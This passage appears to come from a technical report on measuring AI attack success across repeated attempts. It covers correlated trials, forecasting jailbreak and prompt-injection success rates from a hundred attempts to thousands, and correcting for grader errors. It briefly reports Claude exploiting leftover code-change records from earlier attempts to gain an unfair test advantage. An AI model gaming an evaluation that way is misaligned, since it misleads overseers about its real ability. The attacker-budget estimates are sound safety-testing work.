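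where *W* is the average variance of outcomes within a task and *B* is *n* times the variance of the tasks' observed success rates. If all the tasks were alike, *B* and *W* would be equal on average and the estimate would be close to 0.

### When attempts at one task are linked

Repeating the same settings can produce copies instead of new attempts. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, found this problem in their own tests, which had sent a fixed prompt 100 times at temperature 0 with a fixed seed. The responses differed only through small effects of server load, so the team raised the temperature to 1 and reran all the tests. If a request succeeds with 10% of seeds, 100 copies made with one seed have a 10% chance of containing a success, while 100 attempts with independently chosen seeds are almost certain to contain one. A service that reuses stored answers has the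 same effect as a fixed seed.

Attempts can also share an environment. Anthropic's guide for engineers warns that leftover files, stored data and exhausted memory can link the results of separate attempts. In some internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the record of code changes left by earlier attempts.

Suppose a task has a true success rate of 10%, and once one attempt succeeds, all later attempts can copy it. The chance of at least one success in ten attempts (the any-of-10 score) is still 65%, because copying starts only after the first success. But the observed success rate averages 41% instead of 10%. A tester who used that 41% rate would predict an any-of-5 score of 93% for five fresh attempts, when the true score is 41%. If later attempts can also build on unfinished work, the any-of-10 score will be too high as well.

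Attempts that share a machine can fail together. If memory runs out halfway through a session, every later attempt may fail for the same reason, and a broken tool can make all of them fail. The set-up also affects every attempt run on it. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a 6-point difference between set-ups, and running more attempts on the same machine won't average out that effect.

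Account bans make attempts dependent because one failure can prevent all later attempts. If an attacker uses the same account for several tasks, a failure on one can also prevent attempts at the others. Anthropic notes in its card for Opus 5 that repeated attempts make detection more likely, and that its tests give attackers more freedom than most would have in practice. Attempts can therefore be independent in a test without bans even when they wouldn't be in a real attack.

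### Counting a campaign as one trial

Because a skilled attacker reads each answer before choosing what to try next, Kaur argues that the whole campaign is one trial. An expert who sends a hundred messages, each shaped by the last reply, has completed one trial. A second trial must start over with a different person or seed and carry nothing over from the first. Kaur warns that counting every message as a trial inflates the sample size by a factor equal to the number of messages in the campaign.

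The contests in *Adaptive Adversaries* follow this rule, since each one counts as a single win or loss however many messages it contains. The 200-attempt tests in Anthropic's card for Opus 5 are harder to count. The coding test has 8,000 attempts but only 40 scenarios, and Gray Swan had already trained the attacker on those scenarios against earlier models. If one training run produced the attacker, there is only one trial of the training process, so the results don't show how much success would vary if Gray Swan trained another attacker from scratch.

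Public competitions mix many campaigns of different lengths. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 464 people made 271,588 attempts against 13 models. Participants could watch the model's response before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging, and they submitted 67,634. Of these, 8,648 succeeded, which is 3.2% of attempts or 12.8% of submissions. The higher rate includes only attacks that participants thought worth submitting.

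The researchers removed exact duplicates, but an attack with one changed character would still count as new. Participants could also adapt an approach that worked on one model for use on others, and a few skilled people contributed a large share of the results. The number of successes rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts throughout the competition. This steady overall rate doesn't show that attempts were independent, because people could have been learning while also moving on to harder scenarios.

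The average can also be distorted when some attackers make more attempts than others. In a later competition, described in Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5, each person could submit at most one successful attack per scenario and model. Suppose one attacker succeeds half the time and another 1% of the time, and both stop after their first success. The first will make about 2 attempts and the second about 100, so the pooled success rate will be about 2%, while the average of their individual rates is 25.5%. The pooled rate mostly reflects the weaker attacker because that person made more attempts.

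### Restarts, checks and wider intervals

Restarting each attempt from a clean copy removes links caused by leftover files or memory, but attempts are still linked if they share an account, a stored answer or an overloaded server. If the real attacker would carry something over from one attempt to the next, the tester should let it carry over within each campaign and restart between campaigns.

To catch copies, Zhang and colleagues recommend dividing the number of distinct responses to each request by the number of attempts. The median share was 97% to 100% in their corrected tests. In Thinking Machines' experiment, 1,000 runs at temperature 0 produced only 80 distinct texts, a share of 8%. A low share is a reason to investigate but not proof of a fault, because a working filter may return the same refusal every time. The check should compare full responses, because independent attempts at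 a math problem will often reach the same answer through different reasoning.

Attempts can be linked even when a high share of responses are distinct, so testers should also compare sessions. With a 30% success rate, the number of successes in 20 independent attempts has a standard deviation of about 2. If five sessions of 20 attempts each produced 0, 12, 1, 11 and 6 successes, the standard deviation would be 5.5, and some factor would almost certainly be affecting whole sessions. A single session of 100 attempts could not reveal this as clearly.

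A *clustered* interval for the mean treats each task's average as one observation. Mustahsan and colleagues tested GPT-5 on 50 FRAMES questions, with 64 attempts at each, and it answered correctly 77.3% of the time. Treating all 3,200 attempts as independent would give a 95% interval of about 76% to 79%. Their interval, based on the differences between questions, runs from 69% to 86%.

Clustering by task accounts for both the spread and the correlation among attempts at the same task. It doesn't account for a fault that affects many tasks, or for tasks written from the same template. Kaur calculates that if prompts come in families of 25 with a correlation of 0.1 within each family, the effective number of prompts is only 29% of the count. In such cases the interval should be clustered by family, session or attacker instead. The same arithmetic applies when a model grades one answer repeatedly.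 *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports that, on one set of answers, ten ratings carried less information than two independent ones.

Kaur advises against putting the effective number of attempts into the exact Clopper-Pearson formula, which requires a whole number of independent attempts. The alternatives are a Beta-binomial interval or generalized estimating equations, which estimate the mean while allowing results within a cluster to be correlated.

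None of these intervals corrects an any-of-k score that assumes independence when the attempts are linked. For that, a tester can use a formula that holds under any kind of dependence. Let h_j be the chance that attempt *j* succeeds in a campaign where all earlier attempts failed. Then

any-of-k = 1 − (1 − h_1)(1 − h_2) … (1 − h_k)

If attackers learn from their failures, h_j, the chance that attempt *j* succeeds after all earlier attempts have failed, can rise during a campaign. Differences in difficulty between tasks make it fall. Estimating h_j takes many separate campaigns, because each one gives at most one result for each value of *j*. If every campaign continues until it succeeds or reaches *k* attempts, the estimated chance of success within *k* attempts is the share of campaigns that succeeded.

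The formula is most useful when some campaigns end early. If a campaign stops because of an unrelated power cut, the tester can use its results up to that point and leave it out of the later steps. If it stops because the provider banned the attacker, the tester should count it as a failure at every later attempt, because the ban is part of what protects the system.

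## Can a hundred attempts predict the result of thousands?

An attacker may make thousands of attempts at one request, while a tester can run only a hundred. The unbiased formula works only up to the number of stored attempts, so forecasting beyond that requires assumptions about attempts nobody has made.

### A smooth curve

In 2024, two groups of researchers found that any-of-*k* scores rise along smooth curves. *Large Language Monkeys* went up to 10,000 attempts per problem in mathematics and programming. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from that year, solved 82.9% of a sample of 128 competition problems within 100 attempts and 98.4% within 10,000. Hughes and colleagues found the same kind of curve in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, which attacked chatbots through text, images and audio. "Best-of-N" means that the attacker makes N attempts and needs only one success, so it is the any-of-*k*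 score under another name. Both groups fitted the equation

−log(any-of-k) ≈ a × k^(−b)

where the logarithm is natural, and *a* and *b* are positive numbers that depend on the model and the set of tasks. The right-hand side is a power law, so every tenfold increase in *k* divides it by the same factor. When the score is high, −log(score) almost equals the *miss rate*, which is 1 minus the score. The two Llama scores imply that *b* is about 0.54, and that ten times as many attempts divide −log(score) by about 3.5.

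The fit is only approximate. Extending the curve through those two points back to a single attempt gives a score of 11%, whereas Bay and Yearick calculate 27% from the same records. *Large Language Monkeys* also includes curves that don't follow the equation closely, such as the same model's results on formal proofs.

### Why the average falls so slowly

A power law is surprising because, if each attempt at a task succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that all *k* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)^*k*, which falls exponentially as *k* grows. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) reanalyzed records from both studies, covering 128 math problems and 159 harmful requests. Failure rates on individual tasks fell exponentially, and the power law appeared only in the average over tasks.

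Three tasks are enough to show how this can happen.

| Success rate per attempt | All 10 fail | All 100 fail | All 1,000 fail | All 10,000 fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 0.003% | about 0 | about 0 |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | about 0 |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| **Average** | **75%** | **42%** | **12%** | **0.002%** |

Up to 1,000 attempts, the average falls slowly because harder tasks are still failing when easier ones are almost certain to be solved. By 10,000 attempts, no harder tasks remain to keep the average up, so it drops sharply. This always happens eventually if the list of tasks is finite and every task is possible, so a power law can only hold over a limited range.

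This also explains why Llama 3 8B was an exception in the jailbreak data, with an attack success rate that rose faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the attack had succeeded on every request within the attempts allowed, so there was no tail of very hard requests to slow the rise.

They also prove a general result. Suppose that near zero, the density of success rates across tasks is about C × p^(b − 1). Then for large *k*

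−log(any-of-k) ≈ C × Γ(b) × k^(−b)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers between the integers (Γ(4) = 3 × 2 × 1 = 6). Under mild conditions the converse holds too, so a power law in *k* implies a density of this shape. If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, *b* is 1. If every task's success rate is above some minimum, there is no power law at all.

The exponent therefore depends only on the very hard tasks, not directly on the average success rate. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest two reasons why the required tail of very hard tasks appears so often. People who build benchmarks aim for a spread of difficulty, and researchers pay more attention to data with a neat pattern. Neither reason guarantees that a new set of harmful requests will have such a tail.

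### The miss rate under a Beta distribution

The Beta-binomial model, which draws each task's success rate from a Beta distribution, gives an exact formula for the miss rate. We average (1 − p)^k over the distribution:

miss rate = ∫ (1 − p)^k × p^(α − 1) × (1 − p)^(β − 1) / B(α, β) dp = B(α, β + k) / B(α, β)

Here B(x, y) = Γ(x)Γ(y)/Γ(x + y), and the integral runs from 0 to 1. The *k* failures simply add *k* to β. Writing out the gamma functions gives

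miss rate = [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × [Γ(β + k) / Γ(α + β + k)] ≈ [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × k^(−α)

because the second ratio approaches k^(−α) as *k* grows. The exponent is α, so a larger α makes the miss rate fall faster.

If α = 0.4 and β = 4, the mean success rate is 0.4/4.4, or 9%, and the constant Γ(4.4)/Γ(4) is 1.69. The approximate miss rate is then 1.69 × 100^(−0.4) = 0.27 at 100 attempts and 0.11 at 1,000.

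| Attempts | Exact score | Power-law approximation | If every task had a 9% success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40.7% | 32.7% | 61.4% |
| 100 | 73.6% | 73.2% | 99.99% |
| 1,000 | 89.4% | 89.3% | over 99.99% |
| 10,000 | 95.8% | 95.8% | over 99.99% |

In this distribution, about 12% of tasks have a success rate below 1 in 1,000. That is close to the 10.6% that remain unsolved after 1,000 attempts, because an attacker usually needs about 1/*p* attempts to succeed at a task with success rate *p*.

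Bay and Yearick calculate that halving the miss rate takes 2^(1/α) times as many attempts. That is 5.7 times as many when α is 0.4 and 76 times as many when α is 0.16, as in one of the cases below.

### From 100 attempts to 1,000

Feng and colleagues use this formula in a forecasting method called SABER. The tester first makes *n* attempts at each request and counts the successes, *s*. Under the Beta-binomial model, the probability of that count is

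C(n, s) × B(s + α, n − s + β) / B(α, β)

The next step is to multiply these probabilities over all the requests and find the α and β that make the product largest. Because this product, the likelihood, uses counts rather than observed rates, 0 successes in 100 attempts count as evidence of a low success rate, not proof that it is zero.

The last step is the extrapolation. Since the miss rate is proportional to k^(−α), going from *n* attempts to *k* multiplies it by (n/k)^α:

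any-of-k ≈ 1 − (1 − any-of-n) × (n/k)^α

This "anchored" version of SABER starts from the measured any-of-*n* score and no longer needs β. It did best in most of Feng and colleagues' comparisons, but an alternative that calculates the whole curve from α and β did better in some tests where requests had received unequal numbers of attempts.

The paper tests the method on twelve combinations of three attacks, two models (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B) and two graders, using 159 harmful requests. The true scores came from 10,000 attempts at each request, and the predictions for 1,000 attempts came from a sample of 100 of them. Over five repetitions, the predictions missed by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for a baseline. The paper's introduction gives the average error as 1.25, but the twelve errors in the results table average 1.66.

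The baseline, the plug-in estimate, is easy to beat. It gives a request with one success in 100 attempts a 99.996% chance of succeeding within 1,000, and a request with no successes a 0% chance. Its predicted score for 1,000 attempts is therefore almost the same as the any-of-100 score, so its 12-point error is roughly the amount by which scores rose between 100 attempts and 1,000.

An attack called ADV-LLM succeeded on about 63.4% of requests against GPT-4.1-mini within 100 attempts. With α at about 0.16, the anchored formula gives a predicted success rate of 1 − 0.366 × 0.1^0.16, or 74.7%, for 1,000 attempts. The measured rate was 75.2%.

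An average error of 1.66 points is good, but five of the twelve true scores were above 98%, where a forecast has little room to be wrong. The largest error was 6 points, with a prediction of 82.5% against a true score of 88.6%. Nine of the twelve predictions were too low and two were too high. Underestimating is the worse error for a safety test, and Feng and colleagues leave this bias for future work to explain.

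More data makes the predictions more accurate. With 50 attempts per request, the average error in predicting the result of 1,000 attempts was 2.3 points, and with 200 it was 1.3. Using only 40 of the 159 requests raised the error from 1.7 to 2.9 points. Feng and colleagues also derive a confidence interval from the uncertainty in α, but it assumes that the any-of-*n* score is exact and that the Beta distribution has the right shape.

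The formula can also be turned around to estimate how many attempts an attacker needs to reach a target score:

k ≈ n × [(1 − any-of-n) / (1 − target)]^(1/α)

For a target of 95%, using 200 attempts per request, Feng and colleagues predicted 466, 382 and 197 attempts in three cases where the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223. None of these is far from 200. Over longer distances the answer becomes very sensitive to α, because 1/α is an exponent. For ADV-LLM, going from 63.4% to 95% would take about 25 million attempts if α is 0.16, but only about 2 million if it is 0.20. (The paper remarks at this point that a small α means risk grows quickly, which is the reverse of what its own formula implies.)

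### Two attacks that change places

In Feng and colleagues' tests on GPT-4.1-mini, ADV-LLM led at first, but text augmentation overtook it within 15 attempts. The fitted parameters show why, and we can calculate both curves from them (α = 0.16 and β = 0.44 for ADV-LLM, α = 0.37 and β = 2.14 for text augmentation).

| Attempts | ADV-LLM | Text augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 15% |
| 10 | 49% | 50% |
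| 100 | 65% | 77% |
| 1,000 | 76% | 90% |

The measured scores at 1,000 attempts were 75% for ADV-LLM and 93% for text augmentation. ADV-LLM works very often on some requests and almost never on others. Its success rate per attempt is below 1 in 1,000 for about 26% of requests, compared with 11% for text augmentation, according to the fitted curves. Additional attempts help ADV-LLM little because it hardly ever works on most of the requests where it hasn't yet succeeded.

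The ranking of two safeguards can also reverse as the number of attempts grows. Suppose success rates follow the earlier distribution with α = 0.4 and β = 4. One safeguard halves every request's success rate, and another completely blocks a random tenth of the requests and does nothing for the rest. With one attempt, the first cuts the score from 9.1% to 4.5%, while the second cuts it only to 8.2%. With 1,000 attempts, the score is about 86% with the first and 80% with the second. The first loses its advantage because an attacker can offset the halved success rates by making about twice as many attempts.

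### Spending the budget on the hard tasks

Kazdan and colleagues had already used the Beta-binomial likelihood for forecasting in 2025. They calculate the predicted score directly from the fitted distribution, without an anchor, and collect the data using their rule of favoring the tasks with the fewest successes. Once a task has been solved, it gets no more attempts until every other task has been solved too, so most of the budget goes to unsolved tasks.

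Easy tasks provide little information about results at large *k*, but those results depend heavily on whether an unsolved task has a success rate of 1% or 0.01%. Unlike the older curve-fitting methods, the likelihood can combine tasks with different numbers of attempts.

They tested the method on stored results for math problems, programming problems and harmful requests, with 10,000 attempts at each task as the reference. The largest budget was 10,000 attempts in total, which averaged fewer than 100 per task. They used these to predict results for up to 10,000 attempts per task, a much longer extrapolation than SABER's tenfold one. Their predictions were the closest to the true scores across models and datasets, and for some models the mean squared error was more than ten times lower than with other methods. Because this measure squares the errors, a tenfold reduction means a typical error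 would be a little over three times smaller.

One rival method, a straight-line regression, often predicted scores above 100%. As the paper writes it, the line relates the logarithm of the score to the logarithm of *k*. The 2024 equation instead models −log(score) as a power law and can never predict a score above 100%, so it doesn't have this problem. Kazdan and colleagues' other criticisms do apply to any fit of this kind. The scores for different *k* come from the same attempts, so they aren't independent, and some are much noisier than others.

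They also found a flaw in the method from Schaeffer and colleagues' paper, which shares three authors with theirs. The method sorts observed success rates into bins before fitting a distribution. On simulated data with a known exponent, it had estimated the exponent about ten times as accurately as a line fit. But the binning gives too much weight to hard tasks, and the method's forecasts for large *k* were consistently too low.

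It's less clear how much of the improvement comes from choosing the tasks adaptively. Kazdan and colleagues couldn't separate that effect in the real data, so they ran simulations. Adaptive sampling helped most when success rates were spread evenly, or when one task had a rate of 0.01% and the others 10% to 30%. When most tasks were hard, as they would be for a well-defended model that refuses nearly everything, it made little or no difference because both methods spread the attempts in much the same way.

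### When the forecast fails

Some tasks can never succeed, however many attempts an attacker makes. A Beta distribution leaves no room for such tasks, so it predicts that the score will eventually reach 100%. If a share π of tasks is impossible, the score levels off at 1 − π. Feng and colleagues give an extended formula for this:

any-of-k ≈ (1 − π) × (1 − [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × k^(−α))

They derive it in an appendix, but the forecasts in their results table use the version without π. Estimating π is also hard, because an impossible task and a task with a 0.01% success rate usually look the same after 100 attempts. The second has no successes 99% of the time, yet in 10,000 attempts it would succeed at least once 63% of the time.

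Kazdan and colleagues simulated 100 tasks, half of them impossible and half with a 30% success rate, so the true any-of-1,000 score was 50%. Their method predicted too high a score when the budget was small and every task got the same number of attempts, because it couldn't distinguish impossible tasks from hard ones. The forecast approached 50% much faster with adaptive sampling as the budget grew.

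Extrapolating from the prompt-injection scores for Claude Opus 4.5 given earlier produces a similar error with a newer model. A Beta distribution that matches the scores for one and ten attempts predicts about 85% for a hundred, but the measured score was 63.0%. Per-scenario counts would have given a better forecast than two published averages. Even so, a tester who stopped at ten attempts would have had little warning that the curve would soon flatten.

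A task may also seem impossible because the test is faulty. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Llama-3-70B-Instruct solved all but one of 128 grade-school math problems within 10,000 attempts. The exception was the problem mentioned earlier, whose official answer was wrong. A forecaster who didn't know this would have mistaken the error for a limit on the model's ability.

If no task has produced a success, there is nothing to extrapolate from. In the same study, all eight models in the Pythia family, an older set of open models, failed every programming problem, with 10,000 attempts at each. The best-fitting Beta distribution for such data puts every success rate at zero, so it would predict a score of zero for any number of attempts.

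Extrapolation can also fail when no task is impossible. Suppose the miss rate after k attempts is 0.9/k + 0.1/k^0.1, because most tasks are fairly easy and a few are extremely hard. The first term causes most of the decline between 1 and 10 attempts, and a power law through those two points predicts a score of 99.5% at 1,000 attempts. The true score is 94.9%, and it rises very slowly after that.

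Feng and colleagues checked whether a Beta distribution fitted their data. The fit passed in nine of the twelve combinations, was borderline in one and failed in two, where too many requests had success rates near 0% or 100%. The errors in the two failed cases were only 0.5 and 2.3 points, while the borderline case had the 6-point error. Passing the check offers limited reassurance, because the forecast depends on success rates too low to measure in a hundred attempts, and the observed counts mostly test the fit at higher rates.

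A forecast also applies only to the set-up that produced the data. Feng and colleagues stress that α and β describe one set of requests under one combination of attack, model and grader. Their tests drew the "observed" attempts and the true score from the same stored runs, so the set-up didn't change between them. In practice, a provider may later add a filter, and users may make requests that weren't in the tested set. GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B are also well behind current models, and the researchers left out the most expensive models because of the cost.

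Even changing the grader alters the curve. For text augmentation against Llama-3.1-8B on the same requests, α was 0.81 with one grader and 0.54 with the other. The measured scores at 1,000 attempts were 97.6% and 88.0%, a difference several times larger than SABER's average error.

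## How do grading errors affect the score?

Even when testers agree on what counts as a success, a grader can mark a failed attempt as a success (a *false positive*) or a successful attempt as a failure (a *missed success*). The grader's *sensitivity* is the share of true successes that it marks correctly, and its *specificity* is the share of true failures that it marks correctly. A grader with a specificity of 0.99 marks 1% of failures as successes.

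### How false positives add up

An any-of-k score needs only one marked success, so a single false positive can decide the result, and each failed attempt makes one more likely. If a model can't do a task at all and the grader wrongly passes 1% of failures, the chance of at least one false positive in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. The same error rate raises the mean success rate per attempt by only one percentage point.

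| Failures wrongly passed | Impossible task "solved" in 10 attempts | In 100 attempts | In 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | over 99.9% |

To keep the chance of a false alarm below 5% over 100 attempts, the grader must mark fewer than about 1 in 2,000 failed attempts as successes. Few graders of free text are that accurate, and showing that one is would require checking thousands of failures by hand.

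These figures assume that the grader's mistakes are independent. If the grader instead passes every failure on 1% of tasks and none on the rest, it still passes 1% of failures on average, but only 1% of impossible tasks look solved, however many attempts the model makes. The error in the score is smaller, but repeating the test won't reveal it.

Grading errors distort the all-of-k score mainly when the grader marks a success as a failure. If the grader has a sensitivity of 0.99, an agent that succeeds every time has only a 37% chance of a perfect record over 100 attempts.

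### Missed successes

Missed successes lower an any-of-k score, but more attempts can make up for them. If a model succeeds on 5% of attempts and the grader misses one success in five at random, the grader marks 4% of attempts as successes. With 10 attempts, the score drops from 40% to 34%. With 100, it drops only from 99.4% to 98.3%, because the model usually succeeds several times and the grader is unlikely to miss every success.

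More attempts can't compensate for a grader that always misses the same kind of success. Suppose it catches every success on four-fifths of the tasks and none on the rest, perhaps because their answers are in a language it grades poorly. Its average sensitivity is 0.8, and the any-of-100 score is about 80%. Further attempts won't raise the score above that.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan noted this possibility in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, but said it was unclear whether it arises in practice. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) describe a similar case in *Catching One in Five*, which involved testing a chatbot that takes food and drink orders. The tester succeeds by finding a defect. An automatic check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, while a human reviewer confirmed 23 distinct defects, such as items missing from a cart or orders that went wrong at the confirmation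 step.

In a set of 220 conversations, the model that judged them noted a suspected bug in 125. Of these notes, 114 described a problem with the cart or the confirmation step, and the model filed 113 of those under "brand voice" because its scoring form had no suitable category. The check that decided whether a conversation passed didn't use those scores. It failed a conversation only if the chatbot crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule, so running the same conversations a hundred more times would not have helped.

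The miss rate comes from one coffee brand's chatbot and from test conversations that were harder than ordinary ones, so it may not apply to other systems. But safety graders could easily have the same fault. On every attempt, a grader that looks only at the final message will miss harmful help that a model spread over five earlier messages.

### Why late successes are less trustworthy

If attempts at a task are independent, a marked success on attempt 50 is no more likely to be false than one on attempt 1. Across a set of tasks, however, late marked successes are more likely to be false, because they come mostly from hard tasks, where real successes are rare.

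Suppose a model succeeds on 30% of attempts at half the tasks and on 0.1% at the other half. The grader catches every success and wrongly passes 1% of failures. About 5% of tasks' first marked successes are false when they come on attempt 1, compared with about 88% when they come on attempt 20, because almost all the tasks remaining by then are hard ones.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* measured the effect of grading errors in 2024 on two sets of short programming problems. The original tests for each problem were the imperfect grader, and the results of a much larger set of tests were treated as correct. One wrong solution turned decimals into whole numbers and passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. The share of false successes rose with the number of attempts, steeply for Llama-3.1-70B and more gradually for some other models. The researchers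 couldn't explain that difference.

They then counted a correct solution as a gain of 1 and a false one as a loss. When the loss was four times the gain, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in that comparison, even if computing was free. For some models and loss sizes, it was best to make no attempts.

Weaker models also produced false successes at a higher rate. Even with unlimited attempts, some could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, because too many of the solutions that passed were wrong. All these models are now old, but the finding matters for any comparison of a weak model and a strong one that uses the same grader, since grading errors may inflate the weak model's score more.

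*Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in mathematics. Human experts rechecked solutions that an automatic checker had passed, grouped by how many attempts each pass took.

| Attempts needed for a pass | False, according to human experts | According to DS-R1-Qwen-32B | According to Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28% | 12% | 7% |
| 3 to 4 | 35% | 18% | 10% |
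| 5 to 8 | 49% | 24% | 13% |

The researchers worry mainly about lucky guesses, where flawed reasoning leads to a correct final answer. Someone who needs only the final answer might count fewer of these solutions as false. The two model judges' ratings showed the same upward trend as the human experts' ratings but included at most half as many false successes, so a tester who uses a second model to check the first grader's marks may still miss most of the errors.

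### Correcting the success rate

If a tester knows how often the grader errs, simple algebra can remove the average effect. Let *p* be the true success rate at a task and *q* the share of attempts that the grader marks as successes. As with the imperfect checkers earlier, the grader accepts most real successes and some failures, so

q = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

Solving for *p* gives

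p = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Suppose a grader with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.99 marks 3% of attempts as successes. The corrected rate is 0.02/0.89, or 2.2%, and about a third of the marked successes are false. The any-of-k formula gives an any-of-50 score of 78% with the uncorrected 3% and 68% with the corrected rate.

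The order of the steps matters, because a tester who calculates the 78% first and then applies the same correction to it gets (0.78 − 0.01)/0.89, or about 87%. This raises the score when the correction should lower it. The sensitivity of 0.90 and specificity of 0.99 apply to single attempts, but the 78% is for sets of 50. If all 50 attempts fail, the grader has a 0.99^50 chance of marking them all correctly, so its specificity for the whole set is only 61%. Its sensitivity for the whole set is about 96%, since it can catch any one of several successes, or miss a success but wrongly mark a failure in the same set as one. With 61% and 96%, the formula turns 78% into 68%. But the 96% depends on the true success rate, which the tester is trying to find.

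When there are several tasks, the tester has to correct each task's rate for grading errors before averaging. Suppose the same grader marks 20, 3 and 1 successes in 100 attempts at each of three tasks.

| Marked successes in 100 | Corrected rate | Any-of-50 before correction | Any-of-50 after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 21.3% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 3 | 2.2% | 78% | 68% |
| 1 | 0% | 39% | 0% |
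| **Average** | | **73%** | **56%** |

Correcting for grading errors barely changes the score on the easiest task. It reduces the score on the hardest task to zero, because the grader marked one success in 100 attempts there and would mark as many if the task were impossible.

A shortcut works for graders that never miss a success. A set of *k* attempts then has no marked success only if every attempt failed and the grader marked every failure correctly. The true miss rate is therefore the marked miss rate divided by specificity^k. This also holds for an average over tasks if the specificity is the same on all of them. In the 3% example, the shortcut gives 1 − 0.22/0.61, or 64%. This is lower than 68% because the grader in the example does miss some successes, so the shortcut can still be used as a lower estimate. It is useless for large *k* because dividing by a very small number magnifies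 errors. At 500 attempts, specificity^k is 0.0066, so any error in the marked miss rate is multiplied by about 150.

### When the correction fails

When a behavior is rare, the corrected score depends almost entirely on the grader's specificity, which testers seldom know precisely enough. If 3% of attempts are marked as successes, lowering the specificity from 0.99 to 0.98 changes the corrected any-of-50 score from 68% to 44%. At 0.97, the score is zero. If a tester checks 200 known failures and finds that the grader wrongly passed 2, the exact 95% confidence interval for the false-positive rate is 0.1% to 3.6%. Because the upper end is above 3%, every marked success could still be a grading error.

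If the marked rate is below the false-positive rate, the formula gives a negative success rate. Testers usually replace it with zero, but doing this task by task raises the average, because it removes the negative estimates and keeps the overestimates they would have offset. If the grader marks nothing, the formula can't correct for the successes it missed. Zhang, Wang and Lei point out that for the batch with 23 confirmed defects, the formula would return zero or less whatever the grader's sensitivity.

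The denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is called Youden's *J*. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that passes successes and failures equally often. A weak grader has a small *J*, and dividing by a small *J* magnifies every sampling error.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares the correction with *prediction-powered inference*, which doesn't need the grader's sensitivity or specificity. The tester takes the grader's overall success rate and subtracts its average overcount in a random sample that people have also marked. If the grader marks 3% of all attempts as successes, and in a sample of 1,000 it marks 28 as successes and people mark 20, the estimate is 3% − 0.8%, or 2.2%.

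The researchers prove that in large samples this estimate varies less than the Rogan-Gladen one whenever the grader is imperfect, and a version that adjusts how much weight to give the grader does better still. In their simulations with sensitivity and specificity both at 0.6, the Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as the best ones. They also used models to predict which of two chatbot answers people had preferred, with human marks for a tenth of the comparisons (40 to 50 in each set). The 90% intervals for the share preferring one chatbot were 76 to 96 percentage points wide with Rogan-Gladen and 27 to 30 with the best methods.

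These methods estimate a mean. To correct an any-of-*k* score in the same way, a tester can treat the whole task as the unit. People check a random sample of tasks to see whether any of the *k* attempts really succeeded, and the tester subtracts the grader's average overcount on those tasks from the score. This works even if the grader's mistakes are linked within a task. But people also have to read the attempts the grader marked as failures, which could mean reading 50 responses for a single task.

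Error rates that differ between tasks are probably the most serious problem for the Rogan-Gladen correction. Suppose every task is impossible, and the grader wrongly passes 10% of failures on a tenth of the tasks and none on the rest, so its average specificity is 0.99. Correcting with this average leaves the pass rate on the affected tasks at about 10%, and their any-of-50 score stays above 99%. The overall score is therefore about 10% both before and after the correction, although the true score is zero.

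Error rates can also differ between the models a tester wants to compare. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Gemma 4 31B mark exam answers by two smaller models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma 4's *J* was similar for both in mathematics (0.64 and 0.67), but in biology it was 0.18 for Gemma 3's answers and 0.53 for Qwen's. Measuring the error rates on one model and reusing them for the other saves human work, but in biology this produced a confident estimate that the worse model was better. In Fiedler's simulations, a large enough difference in *J* made the corrected comparison less accurate than the uncorrected one. He recommends reporting *J* separately for each model, with an interval.

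A developer may only need to know whether a harmful rate is below some limit. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) convert the limit on the true rate into a limit on the marked rate (the share of responses the grader marks as harmful), then lower it to allow for sampling error in both the test and the grader's measured error rates. Suppose the limit is 5% and the grader has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.99, estimated from 50 harmful and 950 harmless responses marked by people. A true rate of 5% would produce a marked rate of 5.45%. With 10,000 graded responses, the model passes only if its marked rate is below about 4.7%. If the grader's error rates are the same on these responses as on the human-marked ones, the lower limit keeps the chance of passing a model whose true rate is over 5% to about 5%.

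Limits on any-of-k scores are much harder to check this way. Keeping a task's any-of-50 score below 20% requires a true rate below 0.45%. At a true rate of 0.45%, the marked rate is 1.4%, and 1 percentage point of that is false positives.

### Asking the same grader again

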